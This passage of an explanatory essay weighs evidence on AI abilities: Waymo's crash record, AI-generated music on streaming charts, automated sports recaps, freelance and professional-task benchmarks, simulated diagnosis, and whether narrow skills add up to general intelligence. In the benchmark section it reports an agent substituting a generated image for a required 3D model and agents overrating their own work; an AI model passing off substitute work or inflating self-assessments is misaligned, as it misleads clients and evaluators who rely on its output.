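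Waymo cars have also had problems on surface streets. In Atlanta and Austin, they drove past school buses that had stopped with their lights flashing and stop arms out. Waymo said it had finished installing corrective software by November 17, 2025. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry a year later into whether the correction had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after the installation date. None of the bus incidents had led to a collision when Waymo filed its recall. In April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to an impassable flooded stretch of a 40-mile-an-hour road. The recall that followed covered 3,791 vehicles whose software might let them slow down for standing water and then drive into it.

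Some people also drive past school buses, and some drown in flooded underpasses. A list of incidents can't show whether Waymo's cars make such mistakes more often than people do, because it doesn't include how many buses or floods the cars and human drivers encountered.

### Better on average and worse in odd situations

A driverless car can have a low crash rate despite serious weaknesses if the situations that expose them are rare. Suppose human drivers have one crash per million miles everywhere, while a driverless car has a tenth as many on ordinary roads but ten times as many in unusual situations, which make up 1% of its miles. Overall, the driverless car would crash about a fifth as often as human drivers.

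| Share of miles that are unusual | Human crashes in 100 million miles | Driverless crashes in 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 19.9 |
| 10% | 100 | 109 |

In the first row, the car has 80% fewer crashes than people, although it is ten times worse than they are at handling unusual situations such as construction zones and floods. In the second row, the same car with the same abilities has more crashes than people because it drives where unusual situations are more common. Waymo chooses where its cars drive, so its average partly reflects that choice.

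The software is strong where driving requires constant attention in all directions. It doesn't get tired or drunk, and it encounters red-light runners and pedestrians stepping out from behind parked cars often enough that engineers can train and test for both. At a construction site, a person relies instead on knowing what workers and cones are for, and can tell that a lane is closed even if they have never seen cones arranged that way. People also know that a police officer's raised hand overrides a green light.

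A driverless car can also go wrong after recognising a situation correctly. According to Waymo's June recall notice, quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, one cause was that the software wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards. A car may detect a closed lane and still enter it to keep away from a truck. A human driver would also leave their lane in an emergency, but would rarely carry on at speed past people repairing the road.

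Human drivers also make mistakes more independently. If one person misreads a road closure, the next will probably get it right, but cars running the same software are likely to misread it in the same way. A fault that is harmless in one car can therefore become a hazard across the fleet. Engineers can correct every car at once, which nobody can do for human drivers, but the school-bus incidents suggest that the first correction may not be enough.

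Reimer thinks that driverless cars will have to be far safer than human drivers if companies want to expand. Caution about unusual failures is sensible, even though an injury is no worse when a computer causes it. The average risk on familiar streets is a poor guide to the risk for someone who is always in an unusual place, such as a road worker.

### Other operators, other roads

Waymo's record can't be used to judge the whole industry. The IIHS study also counted 50 reportable crashes involving cars from Cruise, a company owned by General Motors, and 10 involving cars from Zoox. But IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that nobody can convert those counts into crash rates, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

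The public record of some other operators is discouraging. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian. In 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. California withdrew Cruise's permits for driverless testing and public service, and both companies' programmes closed. Neither crash shows how safe those cars were on average compared with human drivers, but both are good reasons not to assume that every driverless car is as safe as Waymo's.

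Waymo's results in new cities are more encouraging. By the end of 2024, its cars had driven about 555,000 driverless miles in Austin and had two reportable crashes, a slightly higher rate than that of human drivers, but two crashes are too few to support a conclusion. After 21 million miles there, Waymo's injury rate was 84% lower than the human rate, and the reduction in Atlanta was similar. So the system can keep its advantage in a new city, at least once Waymo has prepared the area and decided that the software is ready.

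However, none of the five cities in Waymo's comparison gets much snow. The published rates also exclude freeways, where California found the hazard and where Waymo is still testing with specialists behind the wheel. A person who learned to drive in Phoenix can usually get around Minnesota in January by driving slowly, if rather nervously, but Waymo's crash record contains no evidence that its cars could do the same.

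## What audiences and newsrooms did with the output

AI-generated songs and match reports, like driverless cars, have a record of real use. Millions of AI songs are now on streaming services, and several large publishers have published automated match reports. In blind tests, listeners had trouble recognising generated songs and often liked them as much as human ones, but streaming audiences have hardly played them.

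### Half the uploads, almost none of the listening

The French streaming service Deezer checks new music with software that looks for the usually inaudible traces that song generators leave in the audio. Deezer says the software misses about two AI tracks in a thousand and wrongly flags fewer than one human track in ten thousand. In January 2025 it found about 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, roughly a tenth of uploads. Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) reports almost 75,000 a day for April 2026. Its *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports about 90,000 a day by June, more than half of uploads at the peak.

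These tracks drew only 1% to 3% of streams, and Deezer judged up to 85% of those streams fraudulent in 2025, compared with 8% across its whole catalogue. Fraudsters upload songs, have bots play them and collect the royalties. The Next Web's *From AI deals to streaming fraud* describes a man named Smith who made more than $8 million by having bots stream hundreds of thousands of AI songs billions of times. Having so many songs presumably helped him avoid notice, because a billion plays of one unknown song would look more suspicious than 5,000 plays each of 200,000 songs.

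If 85% of the AI streams are still fraudulent, genuine listening to AI tracks makes up between 0.15% and 0.45% of all streams on Deezer. Apple Music vice president Oliver Schusser similarly said in April 2026 that more than a third of monthly uploads were entirely AI-generated and that AI music made up less than 0.5% of listening (Alston, 2026, *Apple Music Introducing 'Made With AI' Labels for AI-Generated Tracks*).

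Deezer's figures don't establish its conclusion that people upload AI tracks mainly to commit fraud. Most AI tracks on the service are never played, so a few fraudsters could account for most of the plays while most uploaders are hobbyists. Most streaming fraud also seems to involve other music. Even if AI tracks drew 3% of streams and 85% of those were fake, they would account for only about a third of the 8% of all streams that are fraudulent.

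### Why these shares are a poor measure of taste

Deezer excludes all tracks it identifies as AI-generated from its automatic recommendations and its editors' playlists, and it acknowledges that this drastically limits how many people hear them. By October 2026 it had excluded more than 42 million tracks (Wendel, 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*). Low listening on Deezer is therefore partly a result of this policy and doesn't necessarily mean that people heard the songs and rejected them.

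The two percentages also have different denominators. The share of uploads covers only new tracks, while the share of listening covers the whole catalogue, including decades of older music. Suppose a fifth of all listening goes to tracks uploaded in the past year, and AI made 40% of those tracks. If listeners played new AI tracks as often as other new tracks, AI would get 8% of streams. The real figure is still far below 8%, but that gap is much smaller than the gap between the real figure and 40%.

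Fame probably explains much of the remaining gap. New uploads by people include singles by stars, whose fans search for them by name. Barmack (2026) argues in *Apple Music's Big AI Test* that fans fall in love with artists and not just with songs. Tracks by unknown musicians would be a fairer comparison, since most of them also go almost unheard, but neither Deezer's nor Apple's figures separate them.

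A streaming service could run the missing experiment by putting AI tracks and tracks by unknown musicians into the same playlists at random, without labels, and counting how often people skipped or saved each kind. Deezer already has the software to sort the tracks, but listeners may object to the lack of labels. In Deezer's November 2026 survey, 72% of streaming users wanted to know when a service recommended fully AI-generated music.

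In the same survey, 74% of streaming users thought they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists, while Deezer's internal data showed that 57% of people had some. The two figures may describe different groups, since the survey was not limited to Deezer's customers. The 57% could also be true even if people listen to very little AI music. If 0.3% of the tracks that people save are AI-generated, someone with 280 saved tracks has a 57% chance of having at least one. Still, many people seem to have added an AI-generated song without Deezer recommending it and without realising what it was.

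In surveys, people have become less favorable toward AI music in general. The share who wanted fully AI-generated songs kept out of the main charts rose from 52% in Deezer's 2025 survey to 60% in 2026. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) describes surveys by the entertainment data company Luminate in which net interest in AI music fell from −13% in May 2025 to −20% by November. About a third of people were indifferent. Because of the label effect, these answers are a poor guide to how people would respond to a particular song.

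### The songs that reached the charts

Some AI songs have done well in open competition, but a high chart position doesn't always reflect a large audience. Moderelli (2025) reported in *AI-Generated Song Tops Country Sales Chart* that "Walk My Walk", by an AI act called Breaking Rust, was number one on Billboard's chart of country downloads in November 2025. Few people still buy downloads, and the wrestling and entertainment site Fightful estimates that about 3,000 sales in a week were enough for the top position. A small group of enthusiasts could buy that many. "Celebrate Me", by the AI act IngaRose, reached number one on iTunes in April 2026, but that chart also counts purchases rather than streams.

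In January 2026, a folk-pop song credited to a singer called Jacub topped Spotify's rankings in Sweden. The compilers of the country's official chart excluded it after learning that it was partly AI-made, according to *Partly AI-generated folk-pop hit barred from Sweden's official charts* (Milmo, 2026). The absence of AI songs from a chart that excludes them is therefore not evidence that audiences don't want them.

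"Rubberz", released under the name of the established Los Angeles rapper Fenix Flexin, reached number 58 on the Billboard Hot 100, the main American singles chart, in the summer of 2026. Fenix Flexin denied that the song was AI-generated. Stereogum's *Treblo Appears To Confirm Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Is The First AI-Generated Hot...* (2026) reports that a detection tool from the song generator Treblo rated the recording "very likely" to be Treblo's work, and that the company's co-founder said someone seemed to have used its model to find a sound that millions of people connected with. Treblo gains from the publicity, but another producer had already shown how easily the program could reproduce the song's vocal style. The song had a known artist's name on it, so its success doesn't show how an anonymous AI track would have done.

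The most impressive case was "The Adult I Dreamed Of", a rock ballad by a project called MEOMURU, which came out in South Korea in June 2026 without an established fan base or television promotion. It spread as background music for short videos. On November 13 it reached number one on Melon's Top 100, the chart the Korean music industry watches most closely, and it stayed there for more than a week.

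On November 29 the ballad also won the weekly television contest *Inkigayo*, beating new releases by the K-pop groups ILLIT and TOMORROW X TOGETHER. The contest adds up points for digital music, album sales, social media, votes and airplay. Pyo (2026), in *AI-voiced song beats TXT, ILLIT to top local music show, reigniting debate*, gives the scores:

| Song | Total points |
|---|---|
| MEOMURU, "The Adult I Dreamed Of" | 4,997 |
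| ILLIT, "You're Under Arrest" | 4,834 |
| TOMORROW X TOGETHER, "Angel Bite" | 4,720 |

MEOMURU got 4,883 points from digital music, 113 from airplay and one from voting before the show. It got none for albums, social media or live votes. Its digital score alone was higher than either rival's total, so it must have beaten both on digital music. The ballad had almost none of the organised support that fans give to groups they love, which fits Barmack's argument about artists, but it did well anyway.

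However, people did a considerable part of the work. Pyo (2026) explains in *AI music tops local chart* that MEOMURU belongs to Glorywave, two songwriters who have spent a decade writing for Korean singers. They developed the idea and wrote the lyrics, which describe the gap between the adult a child hopes to become and the one they turn into. The lyrics particularly won over listeners in their thirties and forties. Suno created the melody, arrangement and vocals, and Glorywave then refined the melody and chords and corrected the unnatural Korean pronunciation. Xania Monet, an AI singer that has appeared on Billboard charts, also performs words written by a human poet, Telisha Jones.

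MEOMURU's success is good evidence that a large audience will repeatedly choose a song with a generated tune and voice, at least when professionals have written the words and edited the result. It is weak evidence about the usual output of song generators, because hits are not a random sample of that output. If a hundred AI songs had reached a chart somewhere, that would be about one for every 420,000 AI tracks Deezer has detected. Hits are also rare among songs by unknown human artists, and nobody has published a comparison of the two rates.

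The charts and the blind tests are compatible, because a song on a streaming service first has to reach listeners, while a blind test supplies them. Generators have made it much cheaper to record a pleasant song but no easier to get one heard, and the many new tracks have probably made that harder.

### Match reports for games without a reporter

The Associated Press, a news agency that supplies thousands of outlets, began automating company earnings reports in 2014. Two years later it began automating stories about minor-league baseball games it didn't send reporters to. A spokesperson quoted in Front Office Sports' *ESPN Defends AI Game Coverage Amid Backlash* said the agency used automation where it could free journalists for more meaningful work.

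In 2023, the newspaper publisher Gannett used a system called Lede AI to turn high-school game scores into articles. One soccer report in the *Columbus Dispatch* appeared with unfilled template fields where the teams' nicknames should have been. Other reports were complete but unintentionally comic. The Washington Times (2023) quoted one that called a football game a "close encounter of the athletic kind" and another that described two scoreless quarters as a "Rip Van Winkle imitation". Gannett paused the project in August. Lede AI's chief executive, Jay Allred, said the service gave communities information they would not otherwise have.

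The sports broadcaster ESPN made the same argument in September 2024, when it began publishing AI recaps of women's soccer and lacrosse. ESPN said the recaps would let it cover every match in the two leagues for the first time, and that a human editor would review each one. Within days, its recap of Alex Morgan's last professional match gave the basic facts of the game but didn't mention Morgan, one of the best-known players in American women's soccer history, or her emotional farewell.

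The omission shows the limits of writing from match data. The perfect game that Narrative Science's software put at the top of its report was in the statistics. A record of goals and substitutions, however, would show Morgan leaving the field but not the retirement that had the crowd in tears. Any reporter at the stadium would have known about it, and a modern language model could find out by reading the news if the publisher set it up to do so.

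ESPN later extended the recaps to college baseball and softball and to minor basketball competitions. In July 2026 the Houston Rockets beat the Denver Nuggets 97–86 in a Summer League game, but ESPN's recap was headlined "Rockets' Thornton sparks Nuggets to win". The headline stayed up from Saturday to Monday, when ESPN replaced it with one that was missing a word, and then corrected that too. Front Office Sports' *ESPN Blames Human for Headline Error in AI Article* (2026) reports that ESPN blamed a human editor, not the AI, for the mistakes.

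ESPN may be right, but the explanation makes the record harder to interpret, because editors can add errors to a machine's text and also remove the machine's own errors before anyone sees them. As with Waymo and its remote staff, the public sees only the combined work of software and people. Readers also can't work out an error rate from a handful of embarrassing cases without a count of all the recaps, and reporters sometimes get the score wrong too.

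A simple calculation shows why publishers persist. Suppose each reader of a match report brings in one cent. A reporter costs $150 per game, and attracts 20% more readers than the software because the report is more enjoyable. An editor's ten-minute check of an automated report costs $6, and the software itself costs almost nothing. The publisher's profit or loss would be:

| Who writes the report | Small game (1,000 readers of the automated version) | Big game (100,000 readers) |
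|---|---|---|
| Reporter | −$138 | $1,050 |
| Software, checked by an editor | $4 | $994 |
| Software, unchecked | $10 | $1,000 |

A reporter would write a better report of either game, but it makes sense to send a reporter only to the big one. The small game gets an automated report or none. The software therefore helps readers such as the parents of a high-school goalkeeper, but its advantage comes from cost and volume rather than better writing. In the older experiments, readers found the journalists' reports more readable.

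The table also shows why it is tempting to skip the check, which costs more than half of the small game's income. Front Office Sports' *MLS Publishes Unchecked AI-Generated Game Recaps* describes two AI recaps that Major League Soccer published on its website in 2025 with a notice that no editorial staff had reviewed them. The site had no recaps of the weekend's other matches, so the software may not have replaced anyone there. But one of the two matches was a win for Inter Miami, Lionel Messi's club, which has a large audience. Tom Bogert, who covers soccer for *The Athletic*, said he had done the job himself and knew that paying people to write such reports was not expensive.

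## Tests of whole jobs rather than single tasks

Writing a match report is only one task in a sports reporter's job. The reporter also decides which games deserve coverage, notices things the statistics don't record, such as a star player's farewell, and takes the blame for mistakes. A system could write reports as well as a professional and still be unable to do the rest of the job.

Errors also accumulate over a job. Suppose a project has 20 steps and a program gets each one right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent and a single one spoils the result, the program will complete only 36% of projects correctly (0.95 to the power of 20). If it checks its work and repairs four out of five errors, its success rate rises to 99% per step and 82% per project. A test of one step would not measure this ability to find and repair errors.

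Clients can be unclear as well. Someone who wants a new bathroom may ask for something "modern", give measurements that contradict the floor plan, and reject the first design for a reason she hadn't mentioned. The designer has to work out what she wants, and is responsible if the shower doesn't fit.

### Freelance projects from brief to finished files

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents, which are models that can use software tools over many steps, on 240 complete freelance projects. Most of the projects are past work by freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. The agents received the brief and input files for each project, and people compared the agents' work with the professional's.

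The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, including architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. The average project took the professional 29 hours and cost $633, while the medians were 11.5 hours and $200. One project is to make a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features. Another is to arrange "Singing in the Rain" for particular instruments.

Three evaluators examined each result and decided by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good as the professional's work. Mazeika's team avoided detailed checklists because a design can satisfy every item and still look amateurish.

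The evaluators agreed with each other 94% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable, because nearly every project failed at launch. Two people who each rejected 97% of projects at random would also agree 94% of the time. The evaluators also knew which version was the professional's, so the label effect may have lowered the AI scores. This hardly mattered when agents delivered eight seconds of video instead of eight minutes, but it could matter more as their work approaches professional quality.

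### From six projects to 99

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects. Freelancers had earned $1,720 for those six projects, out of almost $144,000 for the whole set. Of all the agents' submissions, 36% were incomplete and 18% had corrupted or unusable files.

| Scores published | Best agent | Projects completed (of 240) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 6 | 2.5% |
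| By February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 38 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 99 | 41.3% |

The best score nearly quadrupled in July 2026. In June, Udari Madhushani Sehwag, a research head at Scale AI and one of the index's creators, had predicted that agents would not improve quickly, according to the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞's *AI Agent表現不如預期 新研究揭不到5%任務能獨力完成* (2026).

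Some of the rise came from better working conditions. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, note that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that by July they had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional applications. A second agent also criticised each draft, and the first revised it until the critic approved the work or the budget ran out. The Center, which developed the index with Scale AI, found that without a critic, agents overrated their own work.

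But better conditions can't explain all of the improvement. Claude Opus 4.5 already had more time and software when it scored about 4%. In the July tests, Fable 5 completed almost twice as many projects as Opus 4.8, although it had a larger budget because it costs more to run.

The November scores come from *Claude Fable 5.2*, published by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 21.3%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8% and Fable 5.1 scored 17.9%. The difference between Opus 5.5 and Astra is one project out of 240. The 95% confidence interval for Fable 5.2's score runs from about 35% to 48%, so chance is unlikely to explain its lead.

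A client can't hand over only the 41% of projects that the agent would complete, because they don't know in advance which ones those are. They could instead try the agent on every project and hire a freelancer whenever it fails. With an average project price of $633, this would save $100 per attempt at a success rate of 15.8%, or $261 at 41.3%, before paying for the agent. In July, Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project, so a client would have lost money at that limit with the lower success rate. These figures assume that success doesn't depend on a project's price and that spotting a failure costs nothing.

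### Logos, sound effects and bathrooms

The successes in 2025 were mostly in creative work. Agents produced logos, advertisements and sound effects for a retro video game. They also separated a singer's voice from the accompaniment and combined voice-overs with music. They did worse in architecture and game development, where they had to inspect or play what they had made to find faults. Sometimes a house looked different from one picture to the next.

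One of the July projects shows why an attractive picture may not satisfy a client. The brief asked for an accurate floor plan, several furniture layouts and photorealistic images of a redesigned bathroom. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking image, but made it with an image generator instead of the 3D model it was supposed to build. The 3D model itself was crude and malformed. The image might have done well in a blind comparison of pictures, but the client would have had no usable model for viewing the room from another angle.

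An evaluator had to open the 3D file to catch the substitution. The Center for AI Safety also tried an AI judge, which accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. The AI judge ranked the models in roughly the right order, but it couldn't replace a person checking whether the work was good enough.

Fable 5 did better on the bathroom, but the Center thought the result would still not be accepted as finished. It thought the same of Fable 5's animated advertisement and its engagement ring, which had crudely rounded prongs. Fable 5.2 has since completed far more projects, but Anthropic's table gives only an overall score, so it doesn't show whether design improved as much as other work.

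Surprisingly, the agents' success rate was no lower on projects that took professionals longer. Agents could finish in minutes some digital art or code that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly. Astra has since become much better at transcribing string quartets, so the music example may be out of date.

### Why GDPval scores are so much higher

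OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on work from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and property management. It covers the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy and, within each, the occupations with the highest total pay among those done mostly on a computer. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the 1,320 tasks based on their own work.

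For the main results, other experts compared unlabeled AI and human work on 220 of these tasks, usually taking over an hour per comparison. They could sometimes guess the source from its style, and Grok's responses occasionally included its name. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, matching or beating the professional 47.6% of the time. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties), according to Brand and Burnham.

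The gap in scores between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index comes mainly from differences in the work being tested rather than in the models. GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval and 2.5% on the index, although it used a lower reasoning setting on the index.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the work | Tasks written by experts | Mostly past freelance projects |
| Usual output | Documents, spreadsheets and slides | Video, audio, designs and 3D models |
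| Average time for a professional | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| What counts as success | At least as good as the expert's work | As good as the freelancer's and acceptable to a client |

Brand and Burnham attribute the index's lower scores partly to its longer projects and partly to models' weakness with images and sound. The weakness with images and sound seems more important, since agents did no worse on the index's long projects than on its short ones. GDPval also suits language models because over half of its tasks involve research. The index, meanwhile, leaves out some work that models do well, such as back-end programming, because its evaluators couldn't easily inspect the results.

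Neither test covers the uncertain parts of a job, because both give the AI all the information it needs and let it submit its work only once, without asking the client questions. The index excludes tutoring and project management, and GDPval excludes work that depends on talking to other people. Models did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of the context from GDPval's tasks. In the index, the human freelancers may have improved their work after hearing from the client, which would make the comparison harder for AI.

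Some weaknesses were easy to reduce. When a prompt told GPT-5 to check its work carefully, it looked at its finished files in 97% of attempts, up from 15%. The prompt and some technical changes together improved its success rate against the experts by about five percentage points.

A high score still doesn't mean that a model could replace an employee. The research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its staff. Epoch is a single, unusual employer, but its tasks came from an actual workplace.

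These tests also barely cover many occupations. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* counts 29 public tests of AI agents that together cover 924 of 18,797 recorded work tasks, or about 5%. Jobs may also change while researchers are testing agents on them. OpenAI and Upwork report in *Work at the Frontier* that clients are combining tasks in new ways and offering larger budgets for AI-related projects. A fixed collection of older projects can't show how well an agent would do that new work.

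### Diagnosing patients who exist only as text

Medicine has a similar gap between task and job. Microsoft's MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses simulated patients, did far better than a panel of doctors in a 2025 test, but the test covered only part of a doctor's job.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), by Microsoft researchers, simulates diagnosis by turning each of 304 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a series of decisions. The doctor or AI chooses which questions to ask, which tests to order and when to settle on a diagnosis. A separate language model has the full case record and reveals information in response. This is more realistic than an exam question that lists all the relevant facts, because choosing what to find out is a large part of diagnosis.

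King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, reported that the system correctly diagnosed up to 85% of cases. The panel of 21 generalist doctors correctly diagnosed 19.9%, but The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* points out that they worked without search engines, textbooks or colleagues. Generalists would normally look up a baffling case and consult a specialist, so the test probably understates what doctors can do.

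The cases are also a poor sample of everyday medicine because they are rare and complex. A family doctor sees many people with nothing seriously wrong and has to avoid sending them all for tests.

The simulation also left out patients. A doctor may notice that someone is struggling to breathe, or get an embarrassed patient to mention a symptom. The doctor then has to explain the diagnosis, agree on a treatment, see whether it works and take responsibility for the outcome. TechRepublic's *Microsoft’s Medical AI Redefines Diagnostics* adds that Microsoft's cost estimates ignored follow-up care and patients' time and comfort, and that the company had not tested the system in a real clinic. The results are good evidence that AI can outperform unaided generalists at diagnosing difficult cases from written information, but much weaker evidence that it could do a doctor's job.

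### Who entered the tests

General-purpose models achieved all the leading scores on these tests. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* ranks such models and agents built on them, including Manus. The first GDPval comparison used seven general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. MAI-DxO is an orchestrator, a program that coordinates other systems, in this case general-purpose models. It raised the accuracy of models from several companies by an average of 11 percentage points.

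In the early index tests, agents could call on separate, specialised systems to generate images, speech and video. When an agent used Google's Veo to make a video, the result had Veo's weaknesses, such as garbled text. These agents therefore combined general and narrow AI, with a general-purpose model reading the brief and deciding which tools to use.

Nobody entered a collection of narrow programs without a general-purpose model to direct it, so the tests don't show how well such a collection would do. A narrow system can do most of a job that consists largely of one task, as Waymo's cars do. But a song generator and a drawing program together can't read a client's brief for an animated advertisement, notice that the music is too long and shorten it to fit the pictures. In June, according to 蕃新聞, Sehwag said that agents could complete parts of a project but had trouble understanding the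 brief, finishing every part and joining the parts into a coherent whole. Adding another specialised program would not necessarily help with any of these problems.

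## Do many separate skills add up to general intelligence?

The tests of whole jobs do not settle whether a collection of narrow programs could be generally intelligent. Both sides rely mostly on argument, much of it about people. Anyone who thinks separate skills are not enough has to explain what else people have.

### A mind made of simple parts

The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky gave the idea its best-known form in his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*. He pictured the mind as a large collection of simple processes, none of them intelligent by itself. A child stacking blocks, for example, might use separate processes to spot a block, grasp it and judge whether the tower will fall. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, connects this picture with Minsky's 1968 definition of AI as the science of making machines do tasks that would require intelligence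 if people did them. Under that definition, each new task a machine can do is progress in AI. Chollet thinks Minsky's view of the mind is probably wrong, and so is the opposite view of it as a blank slate.

Minsky's picture makes it plausible that intelligence can come from parts that have none. But the processes he describes constantly use each other's results, while an earnings forecaster and a song generator are separate products with no connection. Similarly, car parts that can't drive anywhere on their own have to be assembled before they make a working car.

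A more recent proposal requires much less connection between skills. In *Emergence is Overrated*, Kilov (2026) suggests that AGI could be an "archipelago of experts", with millions of specialised modules for tasks such as diagnosing retinal diseases, planning supply chains and reading legal documents. Each module would be supreme in its own area but only weakly linked to the rest. Kilov argues that human expertise is mostly narrow too, so if people call that intelligence, they should also call the archipelago intelligent.

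### How narrow are human experts?

Kilov collects evidence from many professions. Neurologists did poorly at diagnosing heart cases. Radiologists, who search images for a living, were no better than other people at *Where's Waldo?* Chess experts remember positions from real games much better than novices do, but most of that advantage disappears if the pieces are placed randomly. When researchers arbitrarily changed the rules of bridge, stronger players had more trouble adapting than weaker ones. Expert accountants also struggled more than novices to apply a tax law that replaced an old one.

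Experts often seem adaptable, which is puzzling if they are so narrow. Kilov's explanation is that they have seen a huge number of variations, so a case that looks new to an outsider is familiar to them.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Surgeons' years of practice did not predict their scores on a virtual-reality simulator of keyhole surgery, which Kilov takes as a sign that surgical skill is extremely specific. But he also cites a study in which simulator scores poorly predicted performance on patients, so the simulator may have been a bad imitation of surgery.

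A bigger problem is that most of these studies measure how much an old skill immediately helps with a different task, not how well the expert could learn that task. A neurologist who misreads a heart case today could retrain as a cardiologist in a few years. But if a new disease appeared, someone would have to build another module for a collection of narrow AI systems. The bridge and accounting studies do concern new learning, but they only show that expertise can slow it down.

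### The fortress and the tumour

Transfer is the use of something learned on one task to do better on another. The most famous experiments on it are in *Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980). Gick and Holyoak asked people how a doctor could destroy a stomach tumour with rays, when any ray strong enough to kill it would also destroy the healthy tissue in its path. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. About one person in ten thinks of this unaided.

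Some people first read a story about a general attacking a fortress. Mines on the roads would explode under a large force, so he split his army into small groups that arrived along different roads at the same time. The same approach solves the tumour problem, but people often missed the connection. Kilov reports that in one experiment only 3 of 15 people solved the problem without a hint, and perhaps just one of them had noticed the analogy. In another, 35% to 43% solved it without a hint. When the researchers told people to use the story, everyone solved the problem in one experiment, and 76% found at least a partial solution in another.

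The often-quoted figure of 20% comes from those 15 people, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 48%. Other experiments have had better results. *The effect of spatial structures on analogical problem solving* describes one in which participants also had to invent a scenario of their own. Before any hint, 25 of the 40 people who read a version of the fortress story with explicit spatial details solved the tumour problem, as did 17 of the 40 who read a version without them. According to *Whether Interleaving or Blocking Is More Effective for Long-Term Learning*, Gick and Holyoak later found that people were more likely to succeed without a hint if they had read two stories with the same underlying solution. It helped more if the stories were about different things, such as a fortress and a fire, presumably because they then had only the solution in common.

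Kilov is right that people often fail to notice a useful analogy, but the effect of the hint is hard to reconcile with his archipelago of separate skills. After a one-sentence hint, most people could apply a method from warfare to medicine without any practice at treating tumours. A chess program can't apply its chess skill to planning hospital shifts, even if someone gives it a similar hint. Human skills therefore seem to be connected, even though people often need prompting to use them in a new field.

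Hints don't always work so well. Kilov also cites a study of mathematical problems in which only 50% to 68% of students succeeded, even after the researchers told them exactly which numbers in the old problem matched those in the new one. He concludes that people need knowledge of the new subject both to notice an analogy and to apply it. That seems right, but although this makes analogy harder to use, it doesn't make it unimportant.

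### Doing more with less

Kilov was replying to Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), who think, as they write in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, that skills alone, however many, are not intelligence. A calculator is better at arithmetic than any person, but it can't adapt one of its methods to a different kind of problem. They argue that a gifted mathematician is not "a vast assemblage of diverse calculators" and is often rather bad at calculating. She does "more with less" by explaining more and more with a few basic ideas, while a growing collection of skills only does "more with more".

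The main example is the inverse-square law. Light from a lamp spreads out over a sphere, whose area grows with the square of its radius, so the light is four times weaker at twice the distance and nine times weaker at three times the distance. The same law applies to gravity, electric force and the intensity of sound. Someone who didn't know the law could measure each of the four at a hundred distances and store 400 numbers. With the law, one measurement of each is enough to calculate the rest, as well as the values at distances nobody has measured.

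Kilov accepts that this is real intelligence of the kind they describe, but he thinks it is so rare that their standard would exclude most human thought. Even scientists who repeatedly find unifying ideas may be the lucky few among the many who try. He compares them to people who get 15 or more heads in 20 coin tosses, and estimates that about ten people in 10,000 would do so by chance. The correct figure is about 207, which strengthens his argument. But a principle is just as useful if its discoverer was lucky. A school pupil can apply Newton's law of gravity to a planet she had never heard of before.

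In 2025 Krakauer and colleagues thought that language models had capabilities but that nobody had shown them to have intelligence in this sense. They also thought that researchers couldn't tell from behaviour alone whether the models contained such compact ideas, since a model might get its answers from one general idea or from a vast number of memorised tricks.

Looking inside a model can also be inconclusive. Researchers trained a model called OthelloGPT only on legal moves in the board game Othello, then found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. Another study concluded that this representation was closer to a large "bag of heuristics", or rules of thumb, than to a compact idea.

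Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that every elegant method has a brute-force equivalent. If an archipelago of separate skills could do everything people can, their disagreement with Kilov might be mostly about what to call it. But brute force becomes impractical once skills have to be combined.

### A thousand skills and half a million pairs

A thousand skills form 1,000 × 999 ÷ 2, or 499,500, pairs. Suppose a system can't combine skills by itself, so that engineers who have built one program to translate contracts and another to check them must build a third to check a translated contract. If each program takes one engineer a day, and engineers work 250 days a year, the work grows like this:

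| Skills a job needs | Possible combinations | Years of work for one engineer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 4 |
| 2 | 499,500 | 1,998 |
| 3 | 166,167,000 | 664,668 |

A system that can combine its skills needs only the original thousand skills and a general way of joining them. Most combinations are useless, but if even one in a thousand of the three-skill combinations were useful, engineers without such a system would still have to build about 166,000 programs, and they couldn't know in advance which ones.

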